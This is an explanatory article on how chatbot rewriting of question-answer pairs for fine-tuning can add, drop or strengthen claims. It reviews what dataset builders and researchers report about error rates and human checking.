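# Using a chatbot to rewrite question-answer pairs for fine-tuning: errors, side effects and the need for human checking

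## What rewriting question-answer pairs involves and how it can go wrong

A language model is a program that predicts text piece by piece. Builders who want one to answer questions in a particular field or manner usually train it further on examples of questions with good answers. The available examples are often rough, such as forum threads, support tickets and hurried notes. Many builders therefore ask a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude to fix the grammar, tidy the layout or change the tone, then train on the rewritten examples. The method is cheap and the output nearly always reads well, but it may differ from the original in ways that are hard to notice because the writing is good. Builders therefore have to decide how many of the rewritten examples a person should read before training, and work out which problems that person could find.

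A pair is one training example, made up of a question or instruction and the answer the model should learn to give. The rewriter is the chatbot that edits existing pairs, and the trained model is the one that learns from the edited pairs.

### How a model learns from a pair

Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on question-answer pairs, so that it learns to produce similar answers. A model that has only been trained on a large body of general text just continues the text it is given. In an example from the RLHF Book's chapter *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, such a model may follow the question "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals, whereas after fine-tuning it answers "Paris".

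Both stages of training use the same rule. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. For one pair the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

loss = − Σ log p(next answer token | question, earlier answer tokens)

with one term in the sum for each token of the answer. The upright bar means "given". If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.9, that term adds about 0.1 to the loss; at a probability of 0.01 it adds about 4.6. Each training step adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the answer's tokens become more probable in their places, at the expense of their rivals.

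Builders usually mask the question, so the model reads it but the loss includes only terms for the answer. Raschka explains why with a pair of 1,000 question tokens and 50 answer tokens, where about 95% of the terms in an unmasked loss would come from the question. Even with masking, a rewriter that alters the question changes what the model learns to answer, because each remaining term depends on the probability of an answer token given the question.

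Pang, Di and colleagues (2025) point out in *Token Cleaning* that ordinary fine-tuning treats every answer token, including those in stock phrases, as an equally valid target. They scored tokens by how much a further-trained model improved at predicting them, excluded low-scoring tokens from the loss, and got better results on downstream tasks. Most builders don't filter tokens this way, so if a rewriter opens an answer with "Thank you for your question", the trained model learns those words by the same rule as it learns a voltage or a dose.

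A less obvious error is the loss of a hedge, a word or clause that marks uncertainty or limits a claim, such as "probably" or "in most cases". When a rewriter deletes "probably", the token that replaces it becomes the training target, and training lowers the probability of "probably" at that point. Given enough data, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the pairs. Suppose that 40 of 100 comparable answers began with a hedge and the rewriter kept 10. The best-fitting model will then begin about one in ten such answers with a hedge.

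According to RLHF Book, a model can recover from some noise in its fine-tuning data if more stages of training follow. That doesn't help a builder who stops after fine-tuning. It also may not apply to faults that recur in the same direction, since these are hardly noise.

### Five things builders ask for

*Towards Next-Generation LLM Training* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines data rewriting broadly, to include correcting grammar, improving clarity, paraphrasing, adjusting tone, removing redundancy and even repairing inconsistent meaning. This definition is too broad for identifying what could go wrong, because these tasks differ in how much new content they allow.

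Correcting the language permits the fewest changes, only to spelling, grammar and punctuation. Reformatting changes the layout, such as by turning a paragraph into numbered steps, and is safe only where the layout carries no meaning. *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction*, a method published in 2025 for rebuilding weak pairs, leaves out executable code, tables and format-sensitive mathematics for that reason. Making an answer formal means replacing words throughout, and casual words often have no formal equivalent of the same strength. Adjusting politeness or warmth adds or removes phrases that carry no information about the subject but do affect the manner the trained model learns. Adding explanation requires new content, which the chatbot has to supply from its own knowledge and which can't be checked against the original pair.

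Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, show how the type of request affects the rewrite. They took a sentence from a scientific paper reporting that 46.6% of participants were primary school graduates and had a model rewrite it under five kinds of request, each with an instruction to keep the meaning. For the grammar request, the model changed little more than a hyphen and some word order. For an academic style, it changed "average" to "mean". When asked to please reviewers, it added "Notably" at the start, and when asked for caution, it wrote "approximately 46.6%", which makes an exact figure look like an estimate.

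A single prompt often combines several of these requests, so when the chatbot changes a claim, nobody can tell from the output which request led to the change.

Rewriting also differs from generating new pairs. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes producing billions of new pairs by fitting about 18 million question templates to existing documents. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) goes further by giving a model only the marker that opens a user's turn and collecting 100,000 questions from what it writes next. The boundary between rewriting and generating is not sharp. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Efficient Large Language Model Training*, count producing varied paraphrases as rewriting, while Liang and colleagues class new variations of existing samples as augmentation. The distinction matters for checking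 because a person can compare a rewritten pair with its original, whereas a new pair can only be checked against the facts.

### A worked example

In an invented question-answer pair, a forum user writes, "pi reboots every time i attach my usb drive, any idea why?" Someone replies, "prob undervoltage, get the 3A supply, might be the cable tho". The Pi is a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer that draws its power through a cable from a plug-in supply. Undervoltage means that too little voltage reaches the board, and a 3A supply can deliver three amperes of current.

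A builder asks a rewriter to make the pair correct, formal and polite. The rewriter changes the question to "Which power supply do I need to stop my Raspberry Pi from rebooting when I connect an external hard drive?" and the answer to "Thank you for your question. Your Raspberry Pi is rebooting because of undervoltage. Please replace your power supply with the official 3A model, which provides enough power for any external drive."

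| Rough pair | Polished pair | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "any idea why?" | "Which power supply do I need" | A request for a diagnosis became a request for a product |
| "usb drive" | "external hard drive" | A different device: a memory stick is a USB drive too |
| (nothing) | "Thank you for your question", "Please" | Courtesy added, as the builder asked |
| "prob undervoltage" | "is rebooting because of undervoltage" | Abbreviation gone, as the builder asked; hedge gone too |
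| "the 3A supply" | "the official 3A model" | A detail added |
| (nothing) | "which provides enough power for any external drive" | A claim added |
| "might be the cable tho" | (nothing) | The second possible cause dropped |

The polished answer has 31 words, 15 of which correspond to nothing in the original. Fine-tuning trains the model to produce all 31.

The rewrite left out the cable, which was worth keeping. Boone gives the example of a 5-volt supply that, for each ampere drawn, loses 0.1 volt internally and another 0.1 volt per metre of cable. With a one-metre cable and a current of 2 amperes, the board receives 4.6 volts, low enough to set off the undervoltage warning on some models. Half of the 0.4-volt loss happens in the cable, so replacing only the supply would not remove that half. Boone thinks a supply with a higher current rating may help but is by no means certain to.

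The original reply was also flawed, because nobody in the thread had asked which Raspberry Pi it was. Raspberry Pi magazine's *Power your Raspberry Pi* recommends up to 2.5 amperes for a Pi 3 Model B. Scivision's *Raspberry Pi power stability* gives 3 amperes as the minimum for a Pi 4 or Pi 5 and adds that attached devices can require more. A document from the manufacturer recommends 5 amperes for the Pi 5. Without such a supply, the board limits its USB ports to 600 milliamperes in total instead of 1.6 amperes, and hard drives may fail to work. "Get the 3A supply" could therefore be poor advice for a Pi 5 owner with a hard drive. The rewrite makes a stranger's quick guess read like official documentation, and it adds a promise about "any external drive" that is false for the Pi 5.

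### Faults within a single pair

Researchers studying text simplification, the rewriting of hard text for ordinary readers, had terms for many of these errors before chatbots became common. In *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification*, Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues (2022) sorted errors into insertion, deletion and substitution. Adding "to Alaska" to "I went on a trip last week" is an insertion. Shortening "Yesterday I bought a bagel" to "I bought it" is a deletion. Reporting 200 cats in a shelter that has 100 cats and 200 dogs is a substitution. They graded each error by whether the main idea survived. They also compared insertion to a loss of precision, since it lowers the share of the new text that the source supports, and deletion to a loss of recall, since it lowers the share of the source that the new text preserves.

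For question-answer pairs the list needs six entries.

The first is addition. In the example, the rewrite added the word "official" and the promise about drives. An addition that neither the source nor the facts support is a hallucination. *HAD* (2025), a more recent classification of model errors, uses the label "baseless information" for unsupported content in tasks where the model should stick to the given text.

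Omission is easier to miss, because the reviewer has to notice something that is not on the page. Even a small omission can do a lot of harm. Devaraj and colleagues cite a licence text that allowed extra cover passages "in the Modified Version"; the simplified sentence dropped those four words and so seemed to allow them in any version. For *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification*, Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor (2025) had people label errors in sentences simplified by systems based on language models. Omission was the most frequent content error. Of 2,659 annotations, 19.6% recorded a loss of important content, 15.7% recorded new content that did not belong, and under 1% recorded a text that contradicted itself. The annotators often disagreed about content errors, and simplifying a text encourages cuts more than fixing its grammar does. The figures therefore suggest which faults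 to look for first, but are weak evidence of how often a polishing run produces them.

When a rewrite drops a hedge, the topic and names stay the same and only the strength of the claim changes. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measure this change by subtracting the certainty expressed in the original from the certainty expressed in the rewrite. In one of their examples, a radiology report named a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone. The model Qwen3 (8B), asked only to paraphrase, gave the disease as the cause. Besides words like "may" and "probably", Belem and colleagues count verbs such as "suggest" and phrases that attribute a claim to someone, such as "according to", as hedges. A rewriter aiming for concise prose can easily treat all of these as padding.

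Rewriting can also add qualifications that have no basis in the original text. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, found that recent GPT models, GPT-6-astra most of all, do this when the prompt asks for a paragraph that holds up under review, or even just a scientifically accurate one. When asked only to polish, the same models kept qualifications at the level of the human originals. A builder who adds "and make sure it is accurate" to a grammar prompt may therefore get unsupported qualifications along with the grammar fixes.

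A rewrite can change a number or name outright, or replace it with something vaguer, such as "a stronger supply" for "the 3A supply". It can also swap the terms of a comparison. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) quote a student who argues that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars, so perhaps America is not ready for them. Claude Haiku, instructed to fix only the grammar, wrote that the "drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but still concluded that America is not ready. It also dropped the "perhaps" and added a clause about production costs. The model had an expert's comments on the draft, which may explain the new clause but hardly explain the reversal.

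Rewriting can change what a question asks, so that the answer no longer fits it. This error has no close counterpart in simplification, where a single text is compared with its source. If the rewriter had changed only the question in the Raspberry Pi example, the pair would still have been damaged, because "prob undervoltage, might be the cable" is a reasonable reply to "why?" but an odd one to "which power supply do I need?" A reviewer who reads only the answers cannot catch this error.

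The last entry is an error that was already in the source but now reads as authoritative. The rewriter may have made no mistake, but when it removed the misspellings and the "tho", it also removed the signs a reader might have used to judge how far to trust the reply.

### Faithful and correct

That last fault concerns a different property from the others. A rewritten pair is faithful if it keeps the meaning of the original without adding or dropping anything or making any claim stronger or weaker. An answer is correct if it is true and answers the question, whether or not it matches an earlier version. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) makes much the same distinction between faithfulness to a source and factuality, which it measures against knowledge of the world. In an example from *FaithBench* (2024), a passage states that water has a smell, so a summary that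 calls water odourless is true but unfaithful.

All four combinations occur. The Raspberry Pi 4 runs on 5 volts, so an invented one-line note is enough to show them.

| Rough note | Rewritten note | Faithful? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pi 4 runs on 5v" | "The Raspberry Pi 4 runs on 5 volts." | yes | yes |
| "pi 4 runs on 12v" | "The Raspberry Pi 4 runs on 12 volts." | yes | no |
| "pi 4 runs on 12v" | "The Raspberry Pi 4 runs on 5 volts." | no | yes |
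| "pi 4 runs on 5v" | "The Raspberry Pi 4 runs on 12 volts." | no | no |

A reviewer who only compares the old text with the new will pass the 12-volt error and object to the repair. A reviewer who only checks facts will catch the error and accept the repair, but will miss many lost hedges. "Undervoltage is the cause" may well be true of the machine in question, even though the person who wrote "prob" did not know. Much of the research on rewriting errors only compares the rewrite with its source, and Vendeville and colleagues state that they assume the source to be entirely truthful. That assumption is fair for abstracts of scientific papers but not for forum answers, so a low error rate from such a study doesn't show how many of a builder's pairs were wrong before they were rewritten.

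Once a model has been trained on an error, some definitions also no longer count repeating it as a hallucination. *HalluLens* (2025) uses the word only for output that is inconsistent with the user's input or with the training data. Under that definition, a model that learned "12 volts" from its training pairs and repeats it is wrong but not hallucinating, because the answer is consistent with what it learned.

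### Faults that belong to the whole dataset

Some damage can't be seen in any single pair. "Thank you for your question" is a harmless way to open one answer, but if all 10,000 answers in a dataset begin with it, the model gets the lowest training loss by opening every reply the same way.

Chatbots tend to change different texts in similar ways when they rewrite them. Abdulhai and colleagues had three chatbots revise essays that 86 students wrote in 2021, and plotted each draft before and after revision on a map that places texts of similar meaning close together. The students' own revisions moved their essays short distances in various directions. The chatbots' revisions moved the essays further and nearly in parallel, even when the chatbots were told to make minimal edits, into a region where no human essay lay. All the essays were about self-driving cars, and position on such a map depends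 on wording as well as meaning, so the plot is better evidence of uniformity than of changed arguments. *CLEAR* (2025), a comparison of models that rewrite arguments, found the same tendency by simple counts, with words growing longer and sentences shorter. Average text length fell by between 5% and 37%, except in one collection of very short texts, where it rose by 40%. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reports an analysis by Sourati and colleagues of 880,000 texts, which found that the writing became more alike while the core content survived.

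Some of that uniformity is intended, since a support assistant should sound consistent. But rewriting can change more than style. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) reviews research which found that models trained on machine-written text produce less varied output, and that increasing the randomness of their output does not restore the variety. Rewriting can also make answers sound more certain. A reviewer might approve the removal of "probably" from each of a thousand answers because each sentence is defensible on its own, and only a count of hedges before and after would show that they had disappeared from the dataset.

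Rewriting can harm the questions too. RLHF Book advises that the best training questions resemble those the model will receive in use. People with a failing computer type "pi keeps rebooting help", without capitals and without saying which model of computer they have. If a builder polishes the questions as well as the answers, the model trains on questions that few users will ask in that form. Rewriting only the answers avoids this and also keeps the intent of the questions unchanged.

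## What dataset builders report about their methods and error counts

People who have rewritten a whole dataset are well placed to count the faults, because they have both the original and rewritten pairs. However, they do not always publish a count. Their papers are mostly about the finished dataset or the trained model, and describe the checking in a paragraph or an appendix. Each paper covers one project with its own material, rewriter and prompt, so it can show that a fault occurs and how the builders dealt with it, but it is weak evidence of how often the fault would occur elsewhere.

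### Ten million pairs from the web

Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account, in *MAmmoTH2*. They wanted pairs that would teach a model to reason about mathematics and science. Other builders had asked GPT-4 to invent such pairs, but Yue and colleagues thought the results were biased, too similar and prone to hallucination. They expected the web to hold millions of usable pairs already. They called their dataset WebInstruct and the models they trained on it MAmmoTH2.

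The MAmmoTH2 paper describes training a small text classifier on 100,000 quiz problems and using it to find similar web pages, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 helping to choose the websites. The search produced 18 million documents. Simple rules removed advertisements and other clutter, and the language model Qwen-72B then extracted question-answer pairs, with the option of returning nothing if a page had none. Only about 30% of the documents contained any. The roughly 5 million extracted pairs still contained unrelated text and broken formatting, and many of the answers gave a result without any explanation.

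Yue and colleagues then used Qwen-72B again, along with a version of Mixtral, another open model, to refine the pairs. (They name two different sizes of Mixtral in different places.) Both models reformatted the pairs and, where an answer had no explanation, tried to write the steps leading to it. Using two models was meant to add variety, and probably explains how 5 million pairs became 10 million. Yue and colleagues describe the instructions but do not print the prompt.

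After training on WebInstruct, Mistral-7B, a small open model, improved from 11.2% to 36.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems and gained 14 points on average over seven benchmarks. These gains reflect the dataset as a whole, because the original Mistral had been trained on neither the extracted nor the refined pairs. To see what refinement contributed, Yue and colleagues also trained models on extracted pairs and on refined pairs, using between 1 million and 10 million samples, and tested them on three benchmarks. They plotted the results as curves without giving the numbers, but they reported that fine-tuning on "synthetic data", which seems to mean the refined pairs, improved accuracy on all three.

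Even at face value, this comparison does not separate the effect of better wording from that of added content. Many extracted answers gave only the final result, while the refined versions showed the working. Worked steps would probably help a model learn mathematics even without better wording. Fixing only the grammar is therefore unlikely to produce a similar gain.

The choice of rewriter affected test scores. Yue and colleagues trained three copies of Mistral-7B for the same number of steps, one on pairs rewritten by Mixtral, one on pairs rewritten by Qwen and one on a mixture of the two. The copy trained on Qwen's pairs scored higher than the Mixtral copy on science and engineering questions, 60.6% against 56.5%, but lower on a test of applying theorems, 23.5% against 26.1%. Yue and colleagues write that the mixture consistently outperformed both, but in their figures it came first on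 only three of the five tests.

Results also varied with the source of the rough pairs. Only about 13% of WebInstruct came from forum discussions, which are closer to what many builders start with, and the rest from exam-style pages. A model trained only on the forum part scored lower on four of five tests than one trained only on the exam-style part. The two parts may differ in subject as well as quality, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of quality, but it gives no reason to think that a rewriter can make up for weak originals.

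### What 50 pairs showed

Yue and colleagues spot-checked the refinement on 50 refined pairs drawn at random. A spot check estimates an error rate but removes few errors, because people inspect only a small sample. Human annotators compared each refined pair with its extracted version and judged whether it was correct and significantly better in its format and intermediate steps. They found that 39 pairs (78%) had improved, 5 (10%) had hallucinations introduced by refinement, and 6 were in neither group.

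Yue and colleagues call this a low error rate. Across the whole dataset it would mean a million pairs with hallucinations, although with a sample of 50, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 22%. They also say that the models sometimes changed the intention of the original content, which caused hallucinations, but they do not say how many of the five faulty pairs had this problem.

The dataset builders print eight pairs before and after refinement, five as good examples and three as bad ones, and these are more informative than the percentages. In one of the good examples, an answer about the asymptotes of a function ended in a run of stray "/n" marks, apparently left over from line breaks, so "x=6" appeared as "x=6/n". The model restored the answer and showed the factoring behind it. Rewriting is most useful in cases like this, where the damage is in the formatting and the model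 can work out the correct answer itself.

In one of the bad examples, a student asked whether aggregate demand or short-run aggregate supply would shift if Congress went to war with Canada, and in which direction. The rewriter changed this to how such a war would affect aggregate demand, which reveals that this is the curve that shifts. The original answer said Congress would "likely" pass laws for higher tariffs, but in the rewrite Congress "will implement" them. Yue and colleagues were looking for what had gone wrong with the pair, but they comment on neither change. They object instead that the rewrite attributes a fall in exports to tariffs on imports, which the original did not, and that it omits part of the original's analysis.

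In another bad example, a user wanted a tool that would draw Venn diagrams automatically from a list of subset relations. The person who replied had found a method but couldn't get it to work, because the site did not seem to support the drawing package. Refinement removed most of the relations from the question and replaced the specific report of failure with a general warning that "some features may not work in certain settings". It also added advice to update the software or consult the community, neither of which anyone had suggested in the original exchange.

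Yue and colleagues praise one rewritten explanation for its educational value, but it probably justifies a wrong answer. A quiz question asked which of four remarks was not biased language, and the answer key gave "I think I've been gypped". The rewriting model added that this expression does not directly target a group by attributes such as race. However, "gypped" is generally thought to come from "Gypsy", so the key was probably wrong. The same fault is likely wherever an answer key is wrong, because the model's task was to write steps that lead to the answer it received.

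In another example, about classifying minerals, the original answer listed lustre, streak, breakage and hardness, and the rewriter added crystal form, density and chemical properties. The additions are true, so the new answer is correct but not faithful to the original. An annotator asked whether a pair is correct and better than before will count it as improved. The 78% therefore measures improvement, and nobody knows how many of those pairs kept their original meaning.

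### Prompts that pull in two directions

WebInstruct's rewriters added content because the builders wanted explanations. Other prompts encourage additions less openly. *EarthSE* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is an Earth science benchmark that includes short dialogues based on highly cited papers. Its builders used GPT-4 to produce the dialogues and published the polishing prompt. Although the dialogues are test material, the prompt describes the task as refining data for supervised fine-tuning, and anyone could reuse it for that purpose.

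The prompt tells the model to keep "the original meaning and intent" and to be clear and concise. It also tells the model to "Elaborate on the content with as much detail as possible", retaining specific numbers and names, and to add or modify text where the conversation is not smooth. Elaborating requires the model to add new material, which retaining the existing details does not.

Xu and colleagues also used the sentence about elaborating, word for word, in an earlier prompt for extracting methods and limitations from a whole research paper. It made sense there because the paper contained plenty of detail. At the polishing stage, the model had only the extracted summary. The same instruction would be even riskier with a one-line forum reply. Given "prob undervoltage, get the 3A supply", a model told to elaborate as much as possible could easily add a voltage, a part number and a recommended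 cable length, none of which came from the thread.

Domain experts then scored the dialogues, giving higher marks to those that named specific methods, datasets or events and lower marks to vague ones. These criteria are reasonable for a benchmark, but they reward added detail whether or not the source supports it. Xu and colleagues give no count of unsupported additions.

For their separate question-answer items, they used a much narrower prompt, which told the model to remove references such as "this paper" and leave the meaning unchanged. This is safer, but not entirely safe, because the list of phrases to remove includes "according to the study", which is a hedge.

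Condensing an answer has the opposite risk. Chowdhury, Anonto and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Addressing User-level Security Concerns in Smart Homes Using "Smaller" LLMs*, collected questions from 18 major forums and some smaller sources and kept the longest answer where a question had several, which left 3,319 pairs. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the questions and restructured the answers, then shortened the answers again in a second pass. The average question went from 150 words to 20, and the average answer went from 462 words to 160 after the first pass and 40 after the second.

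Chowdhury and colleagues wanted the short answers to preserve the core meaning, but a 40-word answer can't be strictly faithful to a 462-word one. Much of a long forum post can be cut without loss, but some of it gives the conditions under which the advice holds. In one pair they print, the question is how to integrate a particular smart lock into a home automation system, and the answer is to move the hub closer to the front door, pair the lock and then move the hub back. This is sensible advice for a weak radio signal, but the question doesn't mention that problem, though the longer original may have.

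To test the refinement, Chowdhury and colleagues trained T5-base, a small language model, on 2,383 pairs from each version of the data. They scored its answers by F1, which here measures word overlap with a reference answer, and by BERTScore, which estimates similarity of meaning.

| Training data | F1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Raw forum pairs | 0.43 | 0.54 |
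| Restructured pairs | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Restructured and condensed pairs | 0.53 | 0.73 |

They conclude that refinement made the data better. But all 340 reference answers in the test came from the condensed version, and a model that has learned to write long answers will match a 40-word reference poorly, however good its advice is. The high scores in the last row show that the model learned to write answers like the condensed ones, but not whether those answers were more accurate. Restructuring alone, which is closer to ordinary polishing, made little difference on either measure.

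### Reading every pair

Chowdhury and colleagues also reviewed all 3,319 pairs by hand, which they found manageable because Gemini had already put the pairs into a regular structure. Their work shows that a small team can read a few thousand short pairs. The reviewers fixed inconsistencies, inaccuracies and outdated advice, though outdated advice would usually come from the forum rather than from Gemini. Chowdhury and colleagues do not say how many pairs needed fixing, so their work does not show how often Gemini was wrong.

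A university programming course provides the clearest example of a project that needed a full review. Vassar, Renzella and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Pedagogical LLMs with Supervised Fine Tuning for Computing Education*, wanted a model that would explain error messages to beginners without solving the exercise for them. They took 2,500 question-answer pairs from five terms of course forums, with answers by paid tutors. Automatic filters removed web addresses and proper nouns. GPT-4o then did very light rewriting, correcting spelling and typing errors, adding capitals and marking off code blocks.

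An early model, fine-tuned from GPT-3.5, had what Vassar and colleagues call "prohibitive quality issues", which they don't describe further. In response, five tutors read 500 pairs each and kept only those that met all six criteria. An answer had to be correct, helpful and self-contained. It had to offer suggestions rather than solutions, use a formal but not dismissive tone, and include code only as an example. It could not mention names or specific assignments, and it had to be about understanding the language, bugs or programming style. Of the 2,500 pairs, 528 (21%) passed.

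The 79% figure is not GPT-4o's error rate, because even an answer with no mistakes failed if it gave away the solution or referred to a particular lab exercise. Vassar and colleagues do not report how many pairs failed on each criterion. The result is better evidence of what language correction doesn't fix. Qualified tutors wrote the answers and a capable model cleaned them up, but about four in five were still unsuitable for the purpose.

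Vassar and colleagues report that the model trained on the remaining 528 pairs was far better, and they made it available to more than 600 students. They compared it with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on 50 real student questions, but mainly described differences in style and left rigorous measurement for later. Although the criteria called for a formal tone, the model was more informal than GPT-3.5, much like the tutors themselves. Evidently neither the grammar correction nor the selection had removed the tutors' informal tone.

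When reviewers are free to change anything, the number of pairs they edit will be much higher than the number that were wrong. For *DisastQA* (2026), a benchmark on disaster management, a language model drafted new reference answers to open-ended questions rather than rewriting existing ones, and human reviewers altered 80–100% of the drafts. The reviewers wanted answers to be concise as well as accurate and true to the source passage, so an edit that only tightened a sentence counts the same as one that removed a false claim.

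### Accepting the noise

Some builders decide that checking is not worth doing. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) describes VerIH, a dataset of 7,192 examples for training models to handle conflicting instructions. A chatbot usually receives a system prompt from whoever deploys it and then a request from the user, and it should follow the system prompt if the two conflict. For half of the examples, Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the user's request to conflict with the system prompt.

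The rewriting prompt called for a subtle change that kept the request's intention, style and language. In one example, the system prompt required at least eight highlighted sections and the user wanted a five-step plan for a cheap, healthy meal. Claude added a sentence asking for a concise reply without special formatting.

Zheng and colleagues tolerated the noise from imperfect rewriting because filtering was expensive. They later estimated the noise on a sample of 500 rewritten examples, using an LLM judge (a language model that scores texts in place of a human rater). The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, had also done the rewriting. It found no conflict in 12.47% of the examples. When Claude answered the requests itself, its answers passed the dataset's automatic checks 66% of the time before rewriting and 58% after. Zheng and colleagues attributed the drop to the conflicts making the task harder,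 but some rewrites may also have no longer fitted the checks.

The trained models still improved on tests with conflicting instructions. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 46.5% to 63.5% and Qwen3-14B's from 47.8% to 66.0%. The newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which already scored 91.0%, reached 92.5%.

This result gives only limited support for skipping the checking, because VerIH's training method made it unusually tolerant of bad rewrites. Zheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and is rewarded for good ones. A short program calculated the reward, for instance by counting highlighted sections. If a rewrite failed to create a conflict, it left an ordinary request, like half the dataset, and the program could still reward the right behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning on rewritten answers lacks this safeguard, because the model learns to produce the faulty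 answers.

The gains also do not show that the noise was harmless, since Zheng and colleagues did not repeat the reinforcement learning on a cleaned version of the data. For supervised fine-tuning, they compared filtered with unfiltered data, using 60,000 answers from a larger model in each set. Training on answers that had passed the automatic checks gave a higher score on conflicting instructions (65.3% against 62.4%) but a lower one in mathematics (75.8% against 79.2%). Before this training, the model had scored 93.4% in mathematics. The checks mostly covered things like format and keywords, so the comparison gives little evidence about the effect of false statements.

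In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave nearly the whole process to a coding agent, a language model that can run programs and read the results. The agent selected 10,000 examples from a set of 665,000 questions and answers, most of them about images. It had a smaller model rewrite them, trained a model on the result, analyzed the mistakes and tried again. Before each training run, the agent had to "eyeball" 5–10 rewritten samples.

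This inspection was meant only to let the agent confirm that the rewriting had made the intended change, and fix its instructions if the output was generic or unaltered. A handful of samples is enough for that, and for noticing an unwanted phrase at the start of every answer. But if one pair in a hundred contained a false number, ten samples would include none of those pairs about nine times out of ten.

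With Qwen3.5-9B as the rewriter, the agent's best dataset gave an average benchmark score of 34.1 after 10 rounds and 34.7 after 20. Examples rewritten with fixed templates gave 32.6, and ten times as many randomly chosen examples without rewriting gave 33.7. With Gemma3-4B as the rewriter, the score after 10 rounds was only 32.8, so the choice of rewriter mattered here too. The agent saw the benchmark scores after every round and could adjust to them, which probably accounts for some of the improvement. Kang and colleagues did not count errors in the rewritten examples. They recommend that people or programs review such datasets before anyone relies on them.

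### Why the percentages do not compare

*All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (2026), a benchmark for detecting financial misinformation, used GPT-4.1 to rewrite paragraphs to make them misleading. The rewrites were meant to change the meaning, and they failed if they broke the rules for how to change it. In the final human audit, 2 of 55 "flipping" rewrites failed, as did 3 of 77 that altered numbers and 9 of 47 that altered sentiment. Sentiment rewrites may have failed much more often because sentiment is the hardest of the three to define. A builder who asks for a warmer or more formal tone is asking for a similarly vague change.

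If fewer than 80% of the rewrites passed the audit, an expert revised the texts and the audit began again, until at least 80% passed. The published failure rate therefore could not exceed 20%, however poor GPT-4.1's first attempts were. The sentiment rewrites passed at 80.9%. The published failure rates are residual error rates, the share of faulty items still in the data after checking, so a builder cannot use them to predict the error rate of an unchecked run.

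| Project | Who checked | How many | Share | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebInstruct | Human annotators | 50 of 10 million | 10% | Pairs that gained a hallucination |
| VerIH | The rewriter itself | 500 of about 3,600 | 12% | Requests without the intended conflict |
| Financial texts | Human auditors | 179 | 4–19% | Rule-breaking rewrites left after revision |
| Programming course | Five tutors | All 2,500 | 79% | Pairs that failed any of six criteria |
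| Disaster management | Human reviewers | Open-ended answers | 80–100% | Drafts that a person changed |
| Smart home | The builders | All 3,319 | Not published | |

None of these shares measures how often a rewriter told only to polish a pair changed its meaning, which is the figure a builder most needs. WebInstruct's figure comes closest, but its rewriters also had to write explanations, and its annotators were looking for improvement.

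Most of the builders also checked their own work or had a model do it. They chose the question that the annotators answered, and they had an interest in a favourable result. Yue and colleagues do not say who their annotators were or how often they agreed about the same pair. In the programming course, each tutor read a different batch, so no one can tell whether another tutor would have kept the same 528.

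A model used as a checker also makes errors. In *DataOrchestra* (2026), which rewrites text for the general training that comes before fine-tuning, a language model checked each rewrite for lost content and factual errors. People who reviewed a sample of its verdicts agreed with just over 83% of them. If about one verdict in six is open to dispute and only one rewrite in ten is faulty, the model's mistakes could outnumber the faulty rewrites.

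Failed projects rarely lead to a paper. Vassar and colleagues mention their unusable first model only briefly, and only because a later one worked. The reported error rates therefore come from projects that went reasonably well, and a typical first attempt may be worse. But most of the rewriters in these reports date from 2023 to 2025, and current models are far more capable, so the same prompts might now produce fewer errors. The reports don't show which effect is larger, because none of the builders ran an old and a new rewriter on the same pairs and counted the changes in meaning.

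## Tests of how chatbots change meaning when they edit text

Researchers who study editing itself give several models the same texts and the same instruction, then measure how much the meaning changes. Dataset builders left out this comparison. The researchers' texts are mostly scientific claims, essays and working documents, so their error rates need some adjustment before they apply to question-answer pairs.

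### Five requests to polish a claim

In their October 2026 study, Wu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, rewrite 788 claims from scientific papers. They asked it to fix grammar, improve fluency, match the style of a conference, impress reviewers or sound more cautious. They worded each request in five ways. One wording of the grammar request was "Can you fix the grammar of this text?"

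Four of the researchers then compared 282 rewrites with their originals and found the meaning unchanged in 81.8% of their judgements. The share was 74.5% for rewrites meant to impress reviewers and 78.1% for cautious ones. The rest of the sample came from a side experiment in which the model inserted a single word. Adding a decorative word such as "notable" still changed the meaning in 10% of judgements.

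The standard was strict, since turning "20%" into "approximately 20%" counted as a change. But the figure for cautious rewrites is still too favourable, because Wu and colleagues excluded those with a new hedge just before a number or comparison (26.3% of the cautious ones) before drawing the sample. If these had been included and the annotators had rejected them all, only about 58% of cautious rewrites would have kept their meaning. The annotators also had different thresholds, with one finding a change in 4.7% of judgements and another in 32.7%. None of them checked the rewrites for grammar, fluency or academic style, which are closest to what most builders ask for.

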